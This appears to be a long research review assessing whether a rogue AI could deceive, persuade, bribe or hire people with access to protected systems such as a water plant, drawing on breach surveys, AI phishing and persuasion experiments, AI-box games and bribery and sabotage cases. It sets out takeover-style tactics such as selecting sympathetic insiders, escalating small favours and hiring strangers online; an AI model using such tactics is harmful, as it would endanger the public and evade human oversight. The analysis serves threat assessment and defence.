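The two best-known annual surveys of break-ins both report how the attackers first got in, and neither shows that most break-ins start with a deception. They therefore don't support the common claim in the security business that attackers get in mostly through people, not software, if that is what the claim means. Verizon's survey covers more than 22,000 breaches (incidents in which an unauthorized party obtained data) between November 2024 and October 2025. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on the firm's own investigations during 2025.

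| First step | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Phishing (Verizon) or email phishing (Mandiant) | 16% | 6% |
| Pretexting (Verizon) or voice phishing (Mandiant) | 6% | 11% |
| Stolen passwords and other credentials | 13% | 9% |
| Access that another intruder had already gained | not given | 10% |
| Malicious insiders | excluded | 6% |

Deception was the first step in about 22 percent of cases in Verizon's data and 17 percent in Mandiant's. Software flaws were the most common first step in both. The more common kind of deception differs between the surveys, perhaps because their samples differ. Verizon combines data from almost a hundred contributors, including bulk records of extortion campaigns, while Mandiant's data covers the organizations that call it in. Verizon's first-step figures also exclude breaches caused by employees' errors or deliberate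 misuse.

Verizon also reports a much higher figure: 62 percent of all breaches involve a "human element", meaning any unintentional human contribution at any stage. This includes breaches where an employee sends a file to the wrong address and those where attackers log in with a stolen password without ever contacting its owner. DomainTools reproduces the breakdown from Verizon's 2025 edition: stolen or misused credentials in 32 percent of breaches, social engineering in 23 percent, errors in 14 percent and employees' interaction with malicious software in 7 percent, with some overlap.

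The 62 percent figure is evidence that better software alone would not stop most breaches, but not that attackers deceived someone in most of them. A rogue AI could also use stolen passwords, which it could buy. Verizon found that criminals typically sold access through an ordinary account for about $700 and through an administrator's account for about $1,300.

The first-step figures probably err in the other direction, by missing some deceptions. If an attacker tricks someone out of a password in March and another attacker uses it in June, investigators may see only the login. Mandiant counts a case under stolen credentials when a login with a valid password is the first sign of trouble. If every case in that category, and every case that began with another intruder's access, had really begun with a deception, Mandiant's total would be 36 percent. The same assumption about Verizon's stolen-credential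 cases gives 35 percent. Some attacks in other categories, such as malicious advertisements, also rely on fooling people, so the true figure could be higher still, though it would take generous assumptions to reach a majority.

But neither survey is about hardened systems. The organizations in Verizon's data had fully repaired only 26 percent of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and the median repair took 43 days. Attackers don't need to deceive anyone at a company that leaves known flaws unrepaired for six weeks. To test the claim about hardened systems, we would want to compare places where software flaws are harder and easier to exploit.

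Cloud services offer a rough comparison, because the provider maintains much of the software and the customer mostly controls who may log in. In Mandiant's cloud cases, as SecurityWeek reports them, voice phishing was the first step in 23 percent and email phishing in 15 percent, together about six times the 6 percent that began with exploits. Two criminal groups, one of them Scattered Spider, carried out most of the voice phishing, so the figures might differ in another year.

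Differences between industries are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports that 42 percent of intrusions in retail began with software flaws and 9 percent with phishing. In finance, where companies generally spend more on security, the figures are 22 and 20 percent. But criminals may also target bank employees because deceiving them pays better. Overall, deception accounts for a minority of intrusions into ordinary organizations, and probably matters more where the software is secure.

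### What AI repair of software would change

AI systems are getting better at finding software flaws, and defenders can use them to fix those flaws before attackers exploit them. If defenders succeed, the share of break-ins that begin with deception should rise, even if the number of deceptions stays the same. Removing every breach that began with a software flaw from Verizon's figures would raise deception's share of first steps from 22 percent to 22 out of 69, or 32 percent.

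Attackers would also switch methods. Suppose that those who had relied on software flaws all turned to deception and succeeded a third as often. Deception would then account for about 41 percent of break-ins, but there would be about a fifth fewer break-ins overall. Deception's share can therefore rise even when hardening works. The share mostly reflects how *g*, the chance of getting in through people, compares with *h*, the chance of getting in by technical means, whereas a rogue AI's prospects depend on *g* itself.

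In the short run, social engineering's share of breaches could fall instead, because attackers can also use AI to find software flaws and defenders are slow to install repairs. Finding flaws faster doesn't help a hospital or factory that can't take its machines out of service to update them. Between the last two editions of Verizon's Data Breach Investigations Report, the share of breaches that began with a software flaw rose from 20 to 31 percent, and the number of actively exploited flaws the median organization had to repair rose from 11 to 16. Verizon collected these data before Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model, which shook the industry, according to Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability exploitation now primary origin of data breaches*.

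Security will probably improve unevenly. Well-run organizations will close most of their software flaws, and their attackers will concentrate on staff, contractors and stolen passwords. Other organizations will remain open to both kinds of attack for years. The most dangerous facilities ought to be in the first group, where attacks through people would make up most of the remaining risk.

### Experiments with AI-written messages and cloned voices

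AI may also make deception easier. Mandiant reports that attackers already use language models to write personalized messages and build rapport with targets, though it doesn't consider 2025 the year breaches became the direct result of AI. Controlled experiments can isolate AI's effect on deception better than crime statistics can.

Heiding and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, divided 101 participants into four groups and counted how many clicked a link in an email. Twelve percent clicked when the email was a generic phishing message, and 54 percent clicked when human experts wrote it for the particular recipient. The rate was also 54 percent when an AI tool researched each recipient online and wrote the email without help, and 56 percent when a person could step in. The tool's research was accurate and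 useful for 88 percent of the participants.

With only about 25 people in each group, the experiment can't show that AI and human experts are equally good. Their true rates could easily differ by 20 percentage points in either direction. But the gap between personalized and generic messages is much too large to be due to chance, and the AI achieved that improvement without the hours of research a human expert needs.

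A later experiment found a much lower success rate. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) first tested whether several leading AI models would write phishing emails despite their safety training. They then sent AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers and succeeded with 11 percent of them. This result is a reason not to treat 54 percent as a general success rate for AI phishing, especially since older people are often assumed to be easy targets. The emails and the participants differed between the experiments, and either could explain the gap.

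Employees in company tests click much less often than either group. Verizon reports a median click rate of 1.4 percent for simulated phishing emails and about 2 percent for simulated attacks by phone call or text message, though the second figure comes from only 35 campaigns. Even the generic emails in the 2024 experiment had a click rate more than eight times the median for company email tests, so its participants may have been less guarded than people at work.

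A low click rate is still enough for an attacker who can use anybody. At 1.4 percent, an email to all of the 50,000 people who work on M&S's systems would get about 700 clicks. An email to just 100 of them would have roughly a three-in-four chance of getting at least one, though dozens of people could then report it. An attacker who needs one particular person has only a 1.4 percent chance with a generic email. If personalization raised that to even 10 percent, the attacker could approach a handful of well-placed people, and far fewer people could report the attempt. Personalization therefore matters more for reaching a specific insider than for getting into a company through any employee.

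However, an attacker who gets an employee to click must still get past the company's other defenses, which the experiments did not require. Some forms of login also give an attacker nothing useful even if the employee is completely fooled.

*People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners took a cloned voice for the real person's about 80 percent of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they recognized the clones only about 60 percent of the time, not much better than guessing.

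These listeners were judging recordings, and a live caller also has to answer questions convincingly. But the listeners were paying attention to whether the voices were real, which a busy employee usually isn't. The Arup call suggests that imitations were already good enough in 2024 to get through a meeting with someone who knew the people being imitated. Staff at a help desk that serves tens of thousands of employees have probably never heard the voice of the employee who is supposedly calling, so knowing the right details matters more to an impostor than imitating the voice.

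## Persuasion: what AI can talk people into

A deceived operator poisons the water by mistake. To persuade an operator who knows what a high dose of chlorine does, an AI has to give them a reason that matters more to them than their job, the law and the people who drink the water. This is much harder than deceiving them, but a persuaded operator is more useful to the AI, because learning the truth about the chlorine won't make them stop.

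### Persuasion, manipulation and superpersuasion

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behavior. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that the person can examine. Manipulation bypasses the person's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias, and deception is the kind of manipulation that plants a false belief. Coercion is separate because it works by taking options away.

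Superpersuasion is the ability to persuade well beyond the level of the best humans, but writers disagree about how far beyond. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) describes an extreme form, in which an AI can reliably convince most people of any viewpoint in a single conversation. Clark uses the word for experiments in which AI beat human experts by a few points on a 100-point scale, which an AI could do while falling far short of the extreme form.

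People also use the word for two different kinds of influence, which *Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions*, a forum post, places at opposite ends of a spectrum. At one end, a charming AI builds trust over a long time, reports information selectively, and later uses the trust to get around safeguards. At the other, a short message bypasses conscious thought, acting on the brain as an optical illusion acts on the eye. The post quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who is confident that no intelligence could find ten words that would make him kill himself. Its author agrees about ten common English words, but is less sure about strings of arbitrary characters or five seconds of unrestricted sound. The experiments on AI persuasion all use ordinary text that people read and think about, so they provide no evidence that a message could bypass conscious thought in this way.

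### The AI-box role-plays

Before there were good experiments, both sides of the debate argued about a game. In 2002, Yudkowsky was trying to convince people that they could not safely keep a superhuman AI in sealed hardware with a single text channel to the outside. He offered to play the AI against a gatekeeper, who could resolve in advance never to release it. They would talk in a private chat for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay the gatekeeper $10 if the gatekeeper had not released him by the end. Nathan Russell let him out in March, and David McFadzean let him out in July in a game played for $20.

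Yudkowsky then wrote down rules for later games. The AI player may lie and use any argument, but may not offer real money or make real threats. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the release words doesn't count. The gatekeeper alone decides whether to release the AI, must keep talking until the time is up, and may not consult anyone. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer or a week to think, the AI player can declare that the cure has arrived or that the week has passed.

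Neither player may reveal what they said without the other's consent. Yudkowsky argues that outsiders who read the transcript would insist the arguments wouldn't have worked on them. The secrecy also stops anyone from checking whether the winning arguments would work outside a game. For instance, an AI player might argue that a release would teach the public to take AI risk seriously, which is a good reason to lose a game on purpose but not to release a real AI.

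Later results were mixed. Yudkowsky played three more games for much larger stakes, won one, lost two and then stopped. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI. Tuxedage's overall record was three wins and three losses by the end of 2013. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a game in which the gatekeeper released the AI. In *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player failed to get out and reported that the gatekeeper had found the game uninteresting.

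Yudkowsky calls his results "strictly anecdotal evidence," and that seems right. If the reports are honest, some people who were sure that nobody could talk them into releasing an AI were wrong, at least when a release had no consequences. The games don't show how common such people are, because Yudkowsky chose opponents who said they couldn't imagine losing. The rules also remove the safeguards that matter most to premises 3 and 4. A commenter on the frustrated player's post wrote that they would answer a real boxed AI by thinking overnight and asking other smart people, which the game forbids. Yudkowsky suggested a variant in which a committee of gatekeepers can release the AI only if they all agree, and can tell one another what the AI said to them in private. That would have been a much better test of a two-person rule, but he left it to others to run.

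### AI against expert human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the four experiments that Clark describes, which included nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

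The researchers sought out skilled human persuaders. They ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 members of the public and invited back about the top tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the proposals they expected to argue best, researched them for about eight paid hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The median professional canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations in their career.

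| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Coached debaters against an AI held to human speed and length | 9.7 | 0.0 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practice against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

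The AI's lead seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted the size of the shift very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

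So these AI systems' advantage over champion debaters came from putting many more factual claims into each conversation, not from a technique the debaters lacked. Defenders could presumably remove much of this advantage by requiring staff to discuss unusual requests only by phone or in person. But an AI that only equals a champion debater can still hold thousands of conversations at once, and no human attacker could afford to hire that many skilled persuaders.

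The AI was also far from the extreme form of superpersuasion. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human. That is impressive for a 15-minute conversation, but most of the opponents who talked to the AI still did not support the proposal, and debaters had picked the proposals because they were easy to argue for.

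In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the participants. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. A lasting change of mind may not be necessary if an insider has to act within the hour, but it probably is if they have to wait months for the right shift.

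### Changing minds and prompting action

An attacker wants the operator to act, and changing the operator's opinions may not be enough. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults that tested whether AI can persuade people to act. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could sign a real petition with their own name and email address, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. Talking to a persuasive AI made them 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

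The versions of the AI that changed the most minds weren't the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between changing minds and getting signatures was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few cases, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Comparing the individual strategies gives better evidence. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways of increasing support for a petition but the worst of the eight at getting people to sign, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting the AI mix all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

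The AI's lead over debaters is therefore weaker evidence that it would have a similar lead in recruiting insiders. The debaters lost a contest to change opinions, where facts work best. The donation experiment shows that AI can also beat professionals at getting people to take a small action, but there it used a different approach, telling people what their own gift would achieve.

The petition experiments also measured effort. Participants could click a screen up to 100 times to earn money for the organization behind the petition. The AI persuaded them to make 2.3 more clicks on average, but the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out one of the eight petitions. A dull task is very different from a crime, but it was the closest these experiments came to asking participants to give up something other than a bonus, and the AI had little effect on it.

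For an attacker, the most important finding is that the AI changed behavior mostly among people who already supported the petition, while it changed attitudes mostly among people who had not supported it before. Campaigners know this as the difference between mobilizing supporters and persuading opponents. The analysis was exploratory, meaning the researchers hadn't committed to it in advance, so it needs repeating.

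### What manipulation adds

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Google's Gemini 3 Pro model, which had secret instructions to push them toward one side. One version of the instructions called for manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear, guilt or false urgency. Another gave the model the same goal without the tactics and prohibited deception. A comparison group read cards that presented only one side of the issue.

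The table gives odds ratios for the version with manipulative tactics. The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A ratio of 2 means that talking to the AI doubled those odds compared with reading the cards. The ratios in parentheses were not statistically distinguishable from 1, which would mean no difference.

| Outcome | Public policy | Investment | Supplements |
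|---|---|---|---|
| Held an existing view more strongly | 1.46 | 4.76 | (1.04) |
| Changed sides | 2.10 | 3.44 | 1.42 |
| Agreed to sign a petition or consult an adviser | 1.34 | (1.20) | (1.07) |
| Gave up or risked part of a bonus | (1.25) | 1.52 | (1.16) |

For policies and investments, the effects on behavior were smaller than the effects on belief. In the investment studies, 65 percent of those who started on the other side switched after talking to the AI, compared with 35 percent of those who read the cards. The shares willing to stake a bonus on their choice were closer, at 62 and 52 percent. For petitions, the figures were 40 and 34 percent. The weak results for supplements may partly reflect the cards on that subject, which imitated user reviews and were unusually convincing. The cards were also a form of persuasion, so the ratios measure what a conversation adds beyond reading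 one-sided text.

Instructing the model to use manipulative tactics made little difference to its success in most comparisons. A separate AI system that graded the policy conversations found these tactics in 30.3 percent of the model's replies when its instructions asked for them, and in 8.8 percent when they didn't. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to succeed, although the model may have used those appeals when it was already failing to persuade.

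People may notice when someone is pressing them. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) reports that people preferred AI-written advertisements to human-written ones by 18 percentage points overall, but had no such preference when the advertisement relied on scarcity ("only a few left"). The paper's explanation is that a scarcity appeal alerts readers that someone is selling to them. If so, an AI that tries to frighten or hurry an operator may be less persuasive than one that calmly gives reasons.

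### From signing a petition to betraying a duty

None of these experiments asked anybody to do anything wrong. Signing a petition is legal and takes a minute, and the money participants gave away was a bonus they had just received from the researchers. The participants had also volunteered, and they were paid for their attention. By contrast, a water plant operator who raises the chlorine dose to a dangerous level risks prison and knows that people may die.

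An effect that looks large for a common act can also make little difference to the chance of a rare one. Suppose one operator in 10,000 would poison the water if a stranger asked. An odds ratio of 1.34, the figure for petitions in the DeepMind studies, would raise that to about one in 7,500. An AI would need an odds ratio of about 10,000 to raise a typical operator's chance from one in 10,000 to one in two. Odds ratios measured for petitions may not apply to crimes at all, but the gap between 1.34 and 10,000 gives some idea of how far the experiments fall short of supporting the strong version of the argument.

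A real attacker would have several advantages that the experimenters did not, most obviously time. If every conversation multiplied the odds by 1.34 and none of the effect faded, 32 conversations would be enough to reach an even chance. But effects do fade, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations add up. They also point out that their persuaders were strangers, and that messages from people we already know can be unusually effective. An AI could gain that familiarity by chatting with an operator every evening for a year.

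The attacker can also lie, and lying seems to carry little risk for a persuader. In the policy conversations, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether listeners thought their partner had made things up. Expertise gives some protection. The AI's lead over humans was 5.4 points with listeners who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points with those who knew less. But the difference is small, and a plant operator who is an expert on chlorine may know nothing about the political cause or personal emergency that the AI invents.

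A patient attacker can work up to the crime gradually. One of the better strategies in the petition experiments led people through a series of increasingly specific commitments, and it raised signing by 20.6 points. An AI could ask an operator for a shift schedule, then for a small favor that breaks a rule, and only much later for the crime itself. Each step gives the operator less to report than an open request would, and going along with it gives them more to hide. This would lower *q*, the chance that a target reports the approach, but nobody knows by how much. The experiments did not measure *q*, because the participants had no employer to betray and nobody to tell.

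The experiments therefore make premise 2 quite plausible for small favors. For serious betrayal, it is about as plausible as it was from the record of insider crime alone, except that an AI can make far more attempts than any human recruiter.

### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

Those who think persuasion has a ceiling point first to its difficulty. *Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions* says that human minds differ from one another, behave unpredictably and are only partly visible from outside, so an argument that works on one person may fail on the next. An AI also gets poorer feedback on persuasion than on programming. A computer can check a program in seconds, so an AI can practice programming millions of times, but finding out whether somebody has really changed their mind takes a human participant and sometimes months. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* adds that evolution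 has been improving human persuasion for a very long time, but not human mathematics, so AI may have less room to surpass humans at persuasion than at mathematics.

Listeners also have defenses that software lacks. They can leave, and few people outside a paid study will read an AI's arguments for 14 minutes. They can learn, too. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* reports an objection from the author's friend that society pushes back against new tricks, whereas a computer can be fine one minute and under an attacker's control the next.

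The experiments offer some evidence of a limit to how far one conversation can persuade people. Champion debaters moved listeners only 3.6 points further than random members of the public did, which suggests that skill makes a limited difference in 15 minutes. Making more claims helps, but with diminishing returns. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about 4 points. If each tripling adds the same, the next 4 points would require well over 100 claims in a conversation, or about eight a minute, and few people could take them in. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) also raises the possibility of hard psychological limits, though it predicts that AI will become more persuasive in the near future.

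The opposing case starts with how quickly AI has improved. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people. AI chatbots raised support for a contested immigration policy by about 20 percentage points, while a real campaign video raised it by about 14. An earlier study in a similar setting, with an older model, found no significant difference. A conversation takes longer than a one-minute video, which slightly favors the AI, but the earlier study had the same imbalance.

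Human history also suggests that persuasion can go much further than it does in brief text chats. Cult leaders and dictators have persuaded people to give up their families and commit murder, but they used years of contact, isolation from other opinions and pressure from fellow believers, which a 14-minute text chat can't provide. Commenters on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggest that an AI could build a detailed model of a person and test many arguments on it before using one on the person. If the model was accurate, this would get around the shortage of feedback, although predicting what somebody will say is easier than predicting what would change their mind. Records of real conversations would help with predicting what changes minds. The UK AI Security Institute, which supported the debating experiments, does not share most of the transcripts, partly because someone could use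 them, together with the measured changes in attitude, to train more persuasive models.

Both sides can be right, because an AI might have little influence in one short conversation with a stranger but a great deal over a year as a trusted companion. The existing experiments cover only short conversations with strangers. The idea of a message that overrides judgment in seconds has the least support. Defenders should worry more about slow persuasion, which at least gives them time to notice it.

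### Finding people who are already sympathetic

If AI prompts action mainly among people who already agree, as Hackenburg and colleagues found for petitions, an attacker would do better to look for people already close to acting. This fits the record of espionage, in which most American spies since 1990 volunteered. Much of this debate instead assumes that the AI has to convert someone who is unwilling.

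The earlier model of recruitment shows how much the choice of targets could matter, though the numbers here are invented. If one person in 1,000 agrees to help and 50 in 1,000 report the approach, the AI's chance of getting a recruit before someone reports it is at most about 2 percent. Doubling its persuasive power, so that two in 1,000 agree, raises the limit only to about 4 percent. If the AI instead approaches only people with a suitable grievance, and 50 in 1,000 of them agree and 50 in 1,000 report it, the limit is 50 percent. Choosing targets well can change the rates of both agreement and reporting, while greater skill at argument may change only one.

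Hardly anyone is sympathetic to poisoning a town, so the AI would need people who are sympathetic to something it could connect with the act, such as an operator who already believes that managers are hiding contamination that only a heavy dose of chlorine will deal with. It might find them through what they post online or tell a chatbot. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* proposes that an AI could support many human allies at once and put more effort into those who make progress, so it would not have to know in advance who would succeed.

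This method works much less well against a single site. If 20 people can open a system and one person in 100 has a suitable sympathy, the chance that any of the 20 has it is only 18 percent. If any one of 100 such sites would do, an AI could expect to find about 20 suitable people among the 2,000 with access, and it might succeed with no more persuasive skill than current systems have. If it needed one particular site, it would usually have to convert someone who is unwilling, and no experiment has yet shown that an AI can do that for anything that matters.

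## Payment and coercion: buying or forcing help

To persuade the plant operator, an AI has to give them a reason to want the higher chlorine dose. With payment or coercion, even an operator who thinks the plan is wicked may go along with it to clear a debt or protect their family. But a target who refuses a bribe or a threat can easily report it.

### What insiders and hired hands can deliver

A bribed insider sells whatever access their job gives them, and nearly always knows that they are breaking the rules, even if they are wrong about who is paying. People hired for their labor rather than their access can rent a van, photograph a building, collect a parcel or set fire to a warehouse, often without knowing why.

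A hired hand can seldom open a protected system, because they have no more access than any other stranger. The fence and the login screen at the water plant will stop them however much the AI pays. They could become an insider by taking a job at the plant, but that takes months and exposes them to whatever vetting the plant does. Hired hands are more useful outside the fence, where they can receive equipment, meet an insider in person, or damage the power line that supplies the plant. For a properly closed system, premise 2 (that a rogue AI could get some of the people who can open the system to act on the AI's behalf) therefore depends on insiders, and hired hands mostly assist.

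### The Coinbase bribes

Coinbase, the largest US cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed on 15 May 2025 that criminals had bribed some of its customer-support agents outside the United States to copy customer records. The records included names, addresses, account data and images of government identity documents, according to Claims Journal's *Coinbase Says Bribed Workers Leaked Data to Hacker Seeking $20 Million* (2025). The criminals planned to pose as Coinbase and talk customers into handing over their cryptocurrency. Island's *Latest reports on Coinbase's $400M breach uncover insider bribes and refused ransoms* (2025) puts the number of customers affected at nearly 70,000. Coinbase's statement, reproduced by ForkLog, puts it at less than 1 percent of the exchange's monthly users.

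Coinbase's executives learned of the theft on 11 May, when the criminals contacted them and demanded $20 million to keep quiet. Security Boulevard's *Coinbase Says Breach May Cost $400 Million, Issues $20 Million Bounty* (2025) reports that the company refused, promised to reimburse customers, and put $20 million into a reward fund for information leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction. Within days of the demand, Coinbase estimated that repairs and reimbursement would cost $180 million to $400 million, but warned that the figure could change. Weiss and Roberts (2025), writing in Fortune, call the theft the biggest security incident in the company's history.

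Coinbase told the US securities regulator that in previous months its monitoring had caught support staff looking up records without a business reason, and that it had dismissed them. It concluded that these incidents were part of a single campaign only after it received the ransom demand. A company can therefore catch an insider without exposing whoever is paying them, so premise 3 (that the AI could succeed before anyone exposed it) can hold even where monitoring works.

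The bribes bought only limited access, though. The agents could see customer records, but the criminals got no passwords, private keys or funds. (A private key is the secret number that lets its holder move cryptocurrency.) The criminals still had to deceive customers one at a time to steal any coins. The limits on a support agent's job protected the exchange much as the small dosing pump protects the town.

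The case supports premise 2 for support staff with routine access to data. It is weaker evidence about people who can move an exchange's reserves or open a weapons laboratory, because employers vet and watch those people more closely and they have more to lose. To estimate how often bribery works even on support staff, we would need to know how many of them the criminals approached, how many refused and how many told a manager.

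### Saboteurs hired online for Russia

Russia's sabotage campaign in Europe is probably the closest existing parallel to a rogue AI that hires people it never meets. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, European governments expelled about half of the Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover, and Russia turned to local recruits. *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high* (Cole, 2026) reports an estimate by the risk firm Dragonfly that Russian officers carried out 64 percent of hostile incidents before 2022 and less than 10 percent since 2024.

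The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, keeps a dataset of these attacks with the think tank GLOBSEC. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) counts 151 incidents and 172 perpetrators between February 2022 and February 2026. About 95 percent of the perpetrators had no formal connection to Russian intelligence. Forty-four had a criminal record, and 11 were under 18. Nearly all the perpetrators acted for money, including most of those who sympathized with Russia.

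The pay was low. About half of the perpetrators traveled to the target country for the job, and most of these got only a few hundred euros. *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, a paper from the British defense institute RUSI, reports that recruiters offered a few dollars to spray graffiti, $400 to put up a camera, and as much as $10,000 to kill someone. Recruits often didn't get what they were promised. The 18-year-old who set fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius in 2024 was supposed to receive €10,000 but got a used car.

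It is harder to say how many recruits knew whom they were working for. ICCT identifies 26 people with clear pro-Kremlin views, and all but one knew they were acting for Russian intelligence. That makes 25 out of 172, or about 15 percent, who certainly knew. The real share must be higher, since some who acted only for money will have known or guessed. The youngest recruits often didn't know who the client was, and some couriers apparently didn't know what was in the packages they carried.

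The chance of getting caught is also uncertain. DW reports that of the 110 incidents in the first edition of the dataset, perpetrators carried out 89 and authorities foiled 21, though intelligence services don't announce every plot they stop. We can't use the 172 known perpetrators to work out what share got away, because the dataset includes only people investigators have identified. German authorities recorded 320 suspected acts of sabotage in 2025 and rarely identified anyone. Some of those were probably accidents or ordinary crimes, but small-scale saboteurs seem to have a good chance of escaping.

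Some of the attacks were serious. Recruits burned a shopping center in Warsaw and a London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine, and in 2024 parcel bombs went off at DHL depots in Leipzig, Warsaw and Birmingham. In November 2025, three men blew up a stretch of railway in eastern Poland, and a train narrowly missed the gap. Unlike recruits hired for a single job, one of the three reportedly had a long relationship with Russian intelligence.

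The violence is also increasing. Arson attacks rose from 7 to 14 and incidents with explosives from 4 to 11 in the 12 months to September 2026, compared with the year before, according to a study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) summarized in The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026). The institute fears an attack with mass casualties, according to The News International's *Europe facing growing Russian sabotage threat as attacks surge, report warns* (2026). But it judges that the campaign has failed in its main aim. European governments have not significantly cut their military aid to Ukraine, and their defense spending rose by around 12 percent in both 2024 and 2025.

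Russia's division of work is the most informative finding for the argument about hardened systems. The IISS distinguishes a large group of unskilled recruits, a smaller group with some skills, such as building bombs, and Russian officers, who handle the difficult operations against high-priority targets. Russia uses its own officers for these operations even though it has plenty of money and can hire strangers for a few hundred euros. A rogue AI would have no such officers, so it would have to find skilled people willing to work for it or rely on the semi-skilled group, which is growing.

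### A research center that hid its owner

Some of the saboteurs may not have known who employed them, but they could usually tell that arson was a crime. A Russian propaganda operation in Latin America hid more from its workers. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026) describes how the company banned the ChatGPT accounts of Russian operators who ran the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on relations between India and Latin America. The operators appear to have controlled it through an invented person named Mia Clark, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

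The center employed real people in Latin America, and OpenAI believes they did their research in good faith and did not know they were working for Russians. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that these employees, not an AI, seem to have produced much of what the center published. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, but also to forge leaked documents and write scripts for fake audio recordings. Some of the resulting false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (NPR, 2026) describes how the operators boasted to their superiors about getting stories into the news, though they had a motive to exaggerate their success.

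An AI could presumably play the role of Mia Clark, which required only messages, plausible assignments and regular pay. The employees had little reason to ask for more, because research on migration and trade is legal and dull. The case shows that an employer with an invented name can get honest people to do legal work that serves a dishonest purpose, but it is weak evidence about access to dangerous systems. If the same employer had asked them to enter a water plant at night, they would probably have wanted to know who was asking.

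### AI systems that hire people

AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, can already hire people through RentAHuman, a website built for this purpose. The site advertises more than 787,000 profiles of people for hire and says it holds payments in escrow until the work is done. It suggests sending someone to inspect a shop, collect a package or record an event.

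The site's actual uses have been modest. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, lists requests to taste a food product, review a restaurant and survey the quality of a high school in Haiti. One agent asked for someone to meet "my human David" at the door of a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, calls the site's success symbolic for now and gives the example of a man in Budapest holding a sign saying that an AI hired him. The site has 787,000 profiles, but they are free to create, and far fewer people may have ever done a job. Krook also notes that the site's funding is opaque and that some users call it a scam.

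The agent also normally acts for a human owner, such as David, who wanted the Pepsi. The site therefore shows that software can post a job, choose an applicant and pay, which is all a rogue AI would need from it, but it isn't evidence that an AI has hired people for its own purposes. An AI with an account and a means of payment could also use ordinary freelance sites, where clients and workers often never meet.

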